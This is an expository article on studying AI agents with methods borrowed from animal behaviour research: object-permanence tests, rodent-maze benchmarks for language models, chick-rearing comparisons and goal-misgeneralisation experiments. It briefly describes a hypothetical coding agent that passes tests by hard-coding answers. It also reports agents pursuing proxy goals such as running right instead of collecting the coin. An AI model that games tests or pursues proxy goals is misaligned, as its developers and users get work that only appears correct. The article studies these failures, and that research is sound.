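# Studying artificial agents with behavioural experiments, recordings and lesions

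## Artificial agents as experimental subjects

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a robot running one, that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include programs that play video games, simulated animals that forage in a grid world, and language models that browse the web or edit code. Most current agents choose their actions with an artificial neural network, whose behaviour is determined by anything from a few hundred to many billions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts these numbers until the agent performs well, so its builders can print every number and still not know how the agent works. Some researchers therefore study agents much as biologists study animals. They put an agent in a controlled situation and measure what it does, record the activity inside it, and damage or stimulate parts of it to see what changes.

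### Agents and the networks that control them

Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, described an agent simple enough to understand completely, which lives in a walled arena of 30 by 30 cells. Each life starts with 250 items of poison scattered over the arena and 30 items of food in a zone of 10 by 11 cells in the southwest corner, whose borders the agent cannot sense. Its *observations* come from five sensors. Four detect whether the agent's own cell and the three cells just ahead are empty or contain an item or a wall, but do not distinguish food from poison. The fifth, a smell sensor, does distinguish them, but only in the agent's own cell. The agent's *actions* are to step forward, turn left, turn right and try to eat. A life lasts 150 time steps, and eating takes one time step. The score for a life is the amount of food eaten minus the amount of poison eaten.

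When a score arrives step by step during the agent's life, researchers call it *reward*, and reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that adjust an agent so that it collects more reward. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a harsher world for agents of this kind, called ForageWorld. The arena measures 96 by 96 cells, of which the agent sees a window of 9 by 11. Cows wander away from fixed spawning points, predators give chase, and only sleep restores energy. The reward at each step is

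$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. An agent with all four reserves above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and an agent with all four below it loses 0.3. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when every reserve is above the threshold, but their formula is more lenient: it still pays 0.3 with one reserve low and 0.1 with two. The slip is small, but anyone who wants to explain an agent's behaviour by its reward has to work from the formula.

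The network that turns observations into actions consists of *units*, simple elements loosely modelled on nerve cells. A unit takes the numbers that reach it from other units, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $f$. The result is the unit's *activation*:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

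Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and have weights of 0.8 and −0.5, so their weighted sum is 0.3. If $f$ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the activation is also 0.3. If the second weight were −0.9, the sum would be −0.1 and the activation would be 0. The units in Ruppin's agent are simpler, since each is either on or off.

Units are usually arranged in *layers*, each taking its input from the previous one. In a *recurrent* network, some activations feed back into the network at the next time step, so it retains information about earlier steps. A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, processes a sequence of items such as words and computes for each item how much to draw on the others. When a language model serves as an agent, it typically observes text, such as a web page or an error message, and acts by producing text, such as a command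 to run.

Training sets an agent's weights, which then normally stay fixed while its activations change with every observation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues froze the weights and used arenas the agents had never encountered for all their behavioural analyses, so that they would not mistake continuing learning for a settled skill. Ruppin's agents got their weights through simulated evolution. A network of $N$ units, five of them sensory, has $N(N-5)$ weights, so the smallest networks, with 15 units, have 150 weights and the largest, with 50 units, have 2,250. Evolution starts with 100 agents that have random weights. Agents with higher scores have a better chance of mating, random mutation alters 2% of the weights in their offspring, and the cycle repeats for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

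### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), separated four questions about an animal's behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed in *Nature* a new field, "machine behavior", modelled on these questions (Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

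Ruppin's forager shows how well the questions carry over to artificial agents. The agent starts at a random place and travels until it first eats, then switches to foraging in the neighbourhood. The question of mechanism applies unchanged, as we can ask which units and connections produce the switch. The question of development becomes a question about training, namely when the behaviour appeared and after what experience. There is almost nothing to ask about this forager's development, because its weights are fixed at birth and it learns nothing afterwards, but there is much to ask about a network trained by reinforcement learning.

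The survival value of the switch can mean what it adds to the agent's score. *Concept 1: Machine Behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also counts the consequences that make particular machines more or less common in particular environments. For example, a commercial model that pleases its customers stays in service and gets successors, whether or not the pleasing behaviour was ever rewarded in training. Ruppin's agents have an evolutionary history with real ancestors, while most other systems have a history of human decisions about design, code and training data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) is sceptical about how far biological methods apply to this history, because conventional networks lack true inheritance and developmental constraints. Comparisons across lineages, a standard tool of evolutionary neuroscience, would therefore need substantial reworking before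 they could be informative about machines.

### Two senses of "function"

The question about survival value introduces the word *function*, which has two meanings that are easy to confuse when interpreting damage to a part. In the *causal-role* sense, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The philosopher Robert Cummins set out this sense in 1975. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients, so pumping is a function of the heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) gives the similar example of an engine's pistons, which contribute to a car's capacity to carry people.

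In the *selected* sense, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* points out that the sound a heart makes does not explain why animals have hearts, so the sound is not a function in this sense. It could still have a causal role in a different system, such as when a doctor with a stethoscope uses it to find a faulty valve.

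The two senses of function also differ over damaged parts. A heart with a hole in its dividing wall may pump too little blood to keep its owner alive. On Cummins's account, such a heart lacks the function of circulating blood, whereas on the selected account it has that function but fails to perform it.

Unlike most networks, Ruppin's agents went through fairly literal selection, so both senses of function apply to their parts. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a broader account in which "differential retention" within a single lifetime can create functions, as natural selection does. This would cover a brain that acquires a new concept, and perhaps a trained network. The account fits trained networks only loosely, because reinforcement learning mostly adjusts all the weights slightly at each step and seldom keeps or discards a whole part. In any case, a lesion gives direct evidence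 of causal role, but a claim about selected function also needs evidence from training.

### What agents allow and what they lack

An experimenter studying Ruppin's forager could move the food to another corner and watch where the agent goes. This is a *behavioural test*, and it requires no access to the agent's internals. With access, the experimenter can record every activation at every step and look for units that respond to, say, a recent meal. The experimenter can also deliberately change the internals, which is called a *perturbation*. One kind is a *lesion*, which sets a unit's output to zero. Machine-learning researchers usually call this an *ablation*. Other perturbations add activity, much as an electrode stimulates a brain, or copy activity from one run into another to see whether the behaviour carries over.

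Behavioural experiments, recordings and lesions are all much easier in an artificial agent than in an animal. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists the differences. An experimenter can record every unit's response to millions of stimuli, without noise or fatigue, and return later to the same, unchanged units. She can also read every weight, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strong the connections are. Two laboratories can study an identical subject. Anyone who downloads the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, will find the same car detector in the same place. Lesions are reversible, since the intact copy is still on disk. The experimenter can also start the intact and damaged copies from an identical moment any number of times, while an animal that has solved a puzzle once is no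 longer new to it.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that researchers have more access to these networks than is possible even in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, one of the simplest animals neuroscientists study. When a result from a brain makes no sense, researchers can always suspect an input from a region nobody recorded. Every part of an artificial network can be recorded, so if a result remains unexplained, either the methods of analysis are at fault or the system has no simple explanation.

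This advantage has limits. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some systems sit behind an interface that passes only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run only behavioural tests. Unlimited repeats can also mislead, because a thousand runs of one network are still observations of one individual. A claim about a kind of agent needs several separately trained ones; Simmons-Edler and colleagues used five for their performance curves. Agents that behave alike can still be quite different. Ruppin describes evolved networks of three to five units that differed in this way yet produced similar walking gaits. Neuroscientists often build a model from measurements on several animals, and Ruppin warns that the result may be a chimera, brittle because it matches no single animal. Averages over several trained networks carry the same risk.

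Animal researchers have trouble with experience as well as numbers. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, observe that laboratory studies usually have 10 to 20 animals per group, and that a comparison between captive-born adult chimpanzees and human children mixes up species with age, upbringing and social life. The developer of an agent can hold all of its experience constant, at least in a simulated world. (For a language model the experience includes a vast amount of text, which someone can store but nobody can read through.)

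Artificial agents share no ancestry with us, so when one behaves like a child, we can't cite common descent as a reason to suspect a common mechanism, as we can with a chimpanzee. That reason is weak even for chimpanzees, since Abdai and Miklósi think cognitive processes may diverge between species whose brain structures correspond. An artificial agent's units compute weighted sums and have nothing like the chemistry of a living neuron. Agents also lack a natural history. A biologist who tests food-hiding in ravens can draw on what others know of ravens in the wild, such as what they hide, who steals it and how wide their field of vision is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning has thousands of benchmark tasks but no standard way to analyse or compare what agents do in them.

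### From evolved agents to behavioural tests

The idea of studying artificial creatures as a biologist would predates current systems. In 1992 Bruce MacLennan used the name "synthetic ethology" for work on simulated organisms that evolve ways to communicate. A decade later Ruppin, coming from neuroscience, asked whether evolved agents could shed light on real nervous systems and whether work on them could yield new tools for studying brains. These agents offered what Ruppin called "ideal conditions", with full control over the environment and complete knowledge of both behaviour and network. In one of the early successes, lesions in the forager exposed a single "command neuron" that resembles neurons known from crayfish and sea slugs. But Ruppin acknowledged that recording, clamping and lesioning had so far given only glimpses of how these networks worked, and that nobody had yet applied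 all the methods to one network and compared the results.

Ruppin valued evolved agents mainly as a simple test-bed for ideas and methods. That seems right, and it is the part of the programme that has lasted. Ruppin also rejected the obvious objection that, because evolution can take many paths, we may learn nothing about brains from an evolved agent. Ruppin did wonder whether anyone could produce really complex agents, and whether anyone could analyse them afterwards. Other training methods have since produced such agents.

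By then, interest had spread beyond neuroscience. *Nature* published the machine-behaviour proposal in 2019, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) contrasted the usual effort to explain a model's internals with an effort to predict and shape what agents do in context. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) bases its case for behavioural tests on *equifinality*, which means reaching the same outcome by different routes. For example, two coding agents asked to fix a bug might both pass all the tests, one by correcting the underlying fault and the other by writing in special answers for the cases tested. They would get the same score, but only the first agent's program would also work on cases the tests don't cover.

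Cherep and colleagues put the point formally. Let $\pi$ be an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, $M(\pi)$ its score, and $\phi(\pi)$ the property one cares about, such as its strategy. If there are two policies with

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement $B$, taken from the agent's sequence of actions, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. This is a demanding definition, and it runs in one direction only. If two agents give the same result on such a test, they share the property. If they give different results they may still share it, because $B$ can pick up other differences too. A real test, moreover, covers a limited set of situations and can only approximate the definition.

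The coding agents are invented, like the paper's other examples, but the problem is real. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison between learned walking controllers for simulated robots and simple oscillators that ignore the sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got sharply worse and the oscillators kept going. Abdai and Miklósi describe something similar in people, using a task in which the subject must choose between the hints of someone who saw where food was hidden and someone who did not. Human subjects who explained their choices had used at least three methods. Some reasoned about what the other person knew, some worked out the line of sight, and some went by visible cues such as a turned head.

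Cherep and colleagues argue that scoring agents on speed, safety and cost as well as success would still not be enough, because two policies can match on every score and differ in strategy. They add that researchers cannot include a property until they know that it matters and how to measure it. They accept benchmarks where the score does identify the property of interest. They also see work on the inside of networks as complementary to behavioural tests, which can identify a pattern of behaviour worth explaining before researchers look for the units that produce it.

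## Behavioural tests borrowed from animal laboratories

Animal psychologists have long designed tests to distinguish between strategies that lead to the same result, and an artificial agent can take many of these tests once someone has rebuilt the apparatus in software. One example is the test for *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Children develop this understanding early, and even day-old chicks have shown it.

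### An object-permanence test, step by step

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts an experiment that Chiandetti and Vallortigara ran on chicks. The agent is tested in an arena in the Animal-AI Environment, a three-dimensional simulated laboratory with realistic physics. It sees the arena from its own position and earns reward by touching a green or yellow ball. In a test trial, the experimenters hold the agent still while a ball rolls from the centre towards one side and disappears behind a wall. They then release the agent, which must fetch the ball before time runs out. In some trials the lights go out while the ball is still equally far from both sides, so the agent has to infer where it went.

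An agent could fail this test because it steers badly or has never learned that balls are worth fetching. Voudouris and colleagues therefore included basic trials, such as walking round an obstacle to a ball, and control trials, which use the same arena and rolling ball but leave the ball visible at the end. If an agent fetches the visible ball but not the hidden one, it must be failing because the ball is hidden.

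An agent that simply returns to where it last saw the ball fails because of the blackout, but one that always searches behind the largest wall would still pass most of the chick trials for the wrong reason. Voudouris and colleagues therefore added two tasks from a test battery for primates. In the cup task, the ball drops into one of three compartments with equally wide walls, and the agent must choose which ramp to climb and can't get back out. In the grid task, the ball drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and there are no walls to search behind.

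Voudouris and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the agent's policy directly towards actions that brought reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how the world will change, which should help with hidden objects. They trained five agents with each algorithm, ranging from 2 million steps on basic trials alone to 10 million steps on a mixture that included 300 of the test trials. They compared these agents with 30 children aged 4 to 7, who watched a short video and had 11 practice rounds, and with a set of agents that acted at random. They also tested a hand-written program that approached any ball it could see and went round walls, but had no memory. They would accept only a score above this program's as robust evidence of object permanence. The table gives the percentage of trials passed by some of the participants.

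| | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick task, visible | Chick task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Program without memory | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic trials | 4 | 2 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic and control trials | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

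The result is clearest in the grid task, where the Dreamer-v3 agent whose training included control trials matched the children when the ball stayed visible, but its score fell sharply when the ball was hidden. In the chick task, the same agent scored 21%, above the random agents' 3% but well below a program with no memory, which passed nearly half of the trials.

The cup task provides very little evidence about object permanence in these agents, because they could hardly ever fetch even a visible ball. The children also passed fewer than half of the visible trials, so something other than hiding the ball makes this task hard. Performance also depended on training. Dreamer-v3 passed 80% of the basic trials after training on those alone, but only 18%, worse than acting at random, after further training on the controls. Voudouris and colleagues sensibly limit their negative conclusion to the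 settings and training they used.

### The Animal-AI testbed

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes the environment's more general testbed of 900 tasks, made up of 300 designs in three variants each. The variants differ in details such as the agent's starting position. At the easiest of the ten levels, the agent just fetches food in an open arena. Later levels add obstacles, zones that end the trial on contact, odd colours, periods of darkness, hidden food and choices between different amounts of food. At the last level the agent has to use objects, for example by pulling food out of a danger zone with a U-shaped block.

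The testbed began as a secret set of tests for a 2019 competition, whose entrants knew which objects could appear but not what the tasks were. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, later gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 of the competing agents. The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%, although the children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions. Children and agents did about equally well at fetching food and at simple choices, but the children did better on the more complex levels. The agents also scored very differently on a simple food-fetching task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, which suggests that they relied on features irrelevant to the problem.

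In their 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues added PPO and Dreamer-v3, each trained for 25 million steps in stages that ended with one variant of each of the 300 designs. Although this training included a third of the test tasks, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition. A simple hand-written program would have come 27th, and PPO 61st, one place behind an agent that acted at random.

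The same paper compares agents and children by their *odds* of passing, which are $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. The children's odds were 47 times those of the random agent. The figure was 22 for the competition winner, an agent called Trrrrr, and 6.5 for Dreamer-v3. Voudouris and colleagues describe the children as 47 times more likely to pass, but this confuses odds with probability. Their statistical model gives the random agent odds of 0.048 on the easiest level, or a probability of 4.6%. Multiplying those odds by 47.2 gives 2.28 for the children, and so

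$$p = \frac{2.28}{1 + 2.28} \approx 0.70$$

which makes the children about 15 times as likely to pass. The same calculation gives 52% for Trrrrr and 24% for Dreamer-v3. These are rough figures, because the model assumes that each participant has the same advantage at every level, whereas Trrrrr actually beat the children at fetching food.

How an agent is taught can matter as much as how long it trains. Voudouris and colleagues also built a version of the operant chamber, the box in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. After 2 million steps on the full task, PPO had not learned to press the button. The researchers then used a method that animal trainers call *shaping*, dividing the same number of steps into five stages. The first stage placed the agent right in front of the button, where it was likely to hit it by accident. With shaping, PPO solved some trials, though not significantly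 more than a random agent, and Dreamer-v3, which had already learned the task, improved further.

### Language models in rodent experiments

The agents in these studies were fairly small networks trained entirely in one simulated world, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 language models on nine classic rodent experiments, redrawn as text maps. At each turn the model reads the current map and its last five exchanges, then writes up to eight moves (forward, turn left, turn right or stay). It can also keep notes of up to 500 characters.

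The prompt does not describe the task or its goal, so the model has to infer both from the reward. The test is not quite blind, however, because the prompt also includes advice to repeat what brings reward, keep track of position and test hypotheses. Rats get no such advice, and a language model's training data may well include descriptions of these experiments.

| Experiment | What the animal has to do | Estimated rodent success |
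|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a hidden platform | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal arm by the correct path | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the rewarded arm | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without repeat visits | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a delay, choose the option not shown before | 80% |
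| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever for food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments at a signal to avoid a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time where reward came before | 75% |

The rodent figures average 78.9%. Bugaud estimated them from published learning curves for trained mice and rats, and warns that they are only rough reference points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.7%. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 82.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.1%, and the other three proprietary models scored between 55.6% and 75.6%. The best of the six open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0%, and random moves scored 38.0%.

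The most striking difference was in the radial arm maze, where the animal or model has to remember which arms it has already visited. No open-weight model passed more than 10% of the trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed all of them. With only ten trials for each way of drawing the map, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 72%, but even that would match the rodents.

I would not conclude from the averages that the best models outperform rodents.

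The headline score for each experiment is the best result from three map styles, and Bugaud reports that using a single style lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodent average. The water maze is also much easier in this form because the map marks the "hidden" platform with a symbol. A simple route-finding program passes every trial, whereas a mouse has to learn where the platform is from landmarks around the pool.

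In the shuttle box, by contrast, most of the proprietary models scored only 10% to 40%, while one open-weight model reached 95% and a simple trial-and-error learning program reached 100%. A model that solves the radial arm maze can presumably connect a signal with a punishment. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models got low scores because they act too cautiously at first and run out of steps, but did not test this. One small model's average score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it had to write at once, so Bugaud treats the scores as measuring a model and its interface together.

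### Raising agents like chicks

A rat and a language model tested in the same maze have had very different experiences beforehand. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University tries to remove this difference through *controlled rearing*, raising animals and agents in matching environments. The group uses chicks because they can look after themselves from the first day, so experimenters can control everything they see.

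*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) starts from an experiment with 35 chicks. Each chick hatched in darkness and lived alone in a chamber with two display walls. For five days, it saw only one object, rotating in front of one background. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay near it. The experimenters then showed the familiar object on one wall and a new object on the other, varied the backgrounds and viewing angles, and measured where the chick spent its time. The chicks preferred the familiar object on both old and new backgrounds.

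The agents lived in virtual copies of the chambers. Their reward at each step was the fraction of their view that the object filled. After 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, Garimella and colleagues froze the weights and gave the agents the same tests as the chicks. All 30 agents of the basic design had learned to approach the object when the other wall was blank. But they performed at chance when both objects appeared on the same kind of background, because they had learned the object and its background as a single thing.

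Garimella and colleagues then tried larger networks, a motion-sensitive "eye", recurrent memory, ten times as much training, and vision networks already trained on other images. None of the agents solved the task. Parts of some pre-trained networks did separate the object from the background, which a behavioural test alone could not have revealed. The agents may therefore have had the necessary information and failed to use it.

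An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of reward can affect such comparisons. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that every chick imprinted but only 37% of agents did, and that 87% of chicks but only 5% of agents recognised the object from new angles. These agents earned reward for novelty, which suits imprinting poorly because imprinting is attachment to a familiar object. When Garimella and colleagues rewarded approach directly, nearly all agents imprinted, so the low imprinting rate in the earlier experiment probably had more to do with the reward than with any inability to learn.

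Even when a chick and an agent have matched experience, the chick starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where objects never hid one another, and the chicks still passed object-permanence tests. Wood doubts, however, that such abilities have to be innate. In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, a 2025 essay for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Wood reports that networks with no built-in knowledge of objects developed the same recognition skills as chicks when trained on simulated chick experience. One of the studies behind this claim, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), found that networks could learn to recognise objects across large changes in appearance. The failures in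 the virtual chambers are therefore due to particular agents and training methods, not to a general limit on artificial networks.

### What a pass and a fail justify

Dogs often failed the *invisible-displacement* task, a standard test of object permanence, in early studies. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog that the container is empty. To pass, the dog must look behind the screen. Early researchers concluded from the failures that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts later work which found that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

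Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give a parallel from language models, which struggled with sums involving large numbers. Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into *tokens*, chunks of characters that often occur together, and the model receives each token as a single symbol. If the software cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, but 999999 becomes 999 and 999. To add the two numbers, the model has to match a last token of one digit with a last token of three. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly, so the original failures were partly due to how the numbers were presented.

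A failed test therefore justifies a claim only about this subject with this apparatus and this training. Before attributing the failure to a missing ability, the experimenter needs to show that the subject can pass a control that makes all the other demands of the task. Dreamer-v3 met this condition in the grid task but not in the cup task. Even when a subject passes the control, a second test with different apparatus is useful, because other tests showed that the dogs did not lack the ability in question.

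Passing a test shows that the subject has some method that works in the situations tested. Identifying the method requires controls that rule out the alternatives. The horse Clever Hans, for instance, answered sums correctly by picking up cues that its owner gave unconsciously. Likewise, reaching the platform in CheeseBench's water maze shows that a model can find its way to a goal, but not that it can remember a place.

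Rebuilding a test can introduce new faults. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 experiments on people for use with language models, and warn that mismatched instructions or answer options can distort the comparison. For 15 of the experiments, they also ran the converted version on new human participants and compared the results with the original data. Children provided a similar check in the 2022 study of the Animal-AI Environment, where each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six children.

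Researchers can also overestimate what people would do. Voudouris and colleagues point out in that study that children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until the age of 8 to 10, although the task seems simple. Adults sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, even though they know that nothing could fall upwards into it.

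## Changing the environment to find out what an agent pursues

The chick and rodent experiments measure what an agent can do, but experimenters can use similar controls to find out which goal its behaviour serves. Suppose an agent has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. Its routes fit two goals equally well, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and testing it in more mazes of this kind can't distinguish between them. If experimenters move the cheese, the two goals require different routes, so they can see which one the agent's route fits. In this sense, an agent "pursues" a goal if its actions continue to fit that goal when the situation changes, whether or not it has wishes or intentions.

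Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which situations can separate two goals. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in situation $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be a rival goal, or *proxy*. The situation cannot count against the proxy if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

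which means that every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. A maze with cheese in the corner meets this condition, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere do not.

The same definition explains how training can produce the wrong goal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses no reward in the other 99%, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Real training stops at a nearly optimal policy, so if a loss of 0.01 is close enough to optimal, training could stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

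### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million steps, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

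The raw score can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often reach it by accident. In the replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect better survival, since an agent that avoids monsters and lava comes across more coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin much less often if just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere in a level.

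Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as the agent's goal, but not reaching the wall or moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". The same network also has a *critic*, an output that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, which fits "reach the wall" instead.

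In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

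Later work replaced single demonstrations with systematic comparisons. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, 12 of them on one object and 96 on two objects in succession. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and 100 runs per pair. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$, such that

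$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had not required consistent choices. Goals from the first stage also continued to influence behaviour after the second, so the most recent reward alone is a poor guide to what an agent will pursue.

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more to an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Whether shape or colour matters more evidently depends on the details of the agent and its training.

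### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied the method to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. They prompted the model to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible, without training it on the task, and gave it a text map of the whole grid before each move.

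The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Their wall density ranged from 0, an open grid, to 1, a maze without loops, in steps of 0.2. Arghal and colleagues made ten random grids for each combination of size and density, ran the model ten times on each grid, and stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. A search algorithm found the optimal policy, the best move or moves from every square. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in full mazes.

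An agent that pursues the goal with limited skill would show this pattern, but so might an agent with a habit that works well in easy grids. Arghal and colleagues therefore rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, transposed them (exchanging rows and columns) or swapped start and goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of the changes significantly affected success or accuracy, and the measured effects were small.

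This result is weaker than it looks, because the goals in the original grids may already have lain in all directions. If so, a habit of moving right would help in some grids and hurt in others, and reflecting every grid would leave the average about the same. The size of the change within each pair would be a more sensitive measure.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. However, 97.2% of its moves in these grids were optimal, so the 75% covers only a small share of its moves, and even a random wrong move would often bring the agent closer to the key.

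The two-path test is better designed for detecting a preference. Each grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The expected rate would be about half if the model had no preference for the key or for one side of the grid. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs and in 75.5% of runs on identical grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance.

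Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also explain the behaviour, because it described how keys and doors work and included an instruction, marked as important, to pick up the key before trying to open a door. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but a version with an unfamiliar object and no such instruction could.

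The researchers also trained decoders, simple models that read a variable from internal activity, to reconstruct the map from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. The best type of decoder identified around 70% of squares correctly. On the 11-by-11 grids it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder. The decoded maps were blurred, but the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. After the reasoning, the decoded maps were less accurate (60%, down from 75%), but decoders predicted the model's next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%, where guessing would give 25%).

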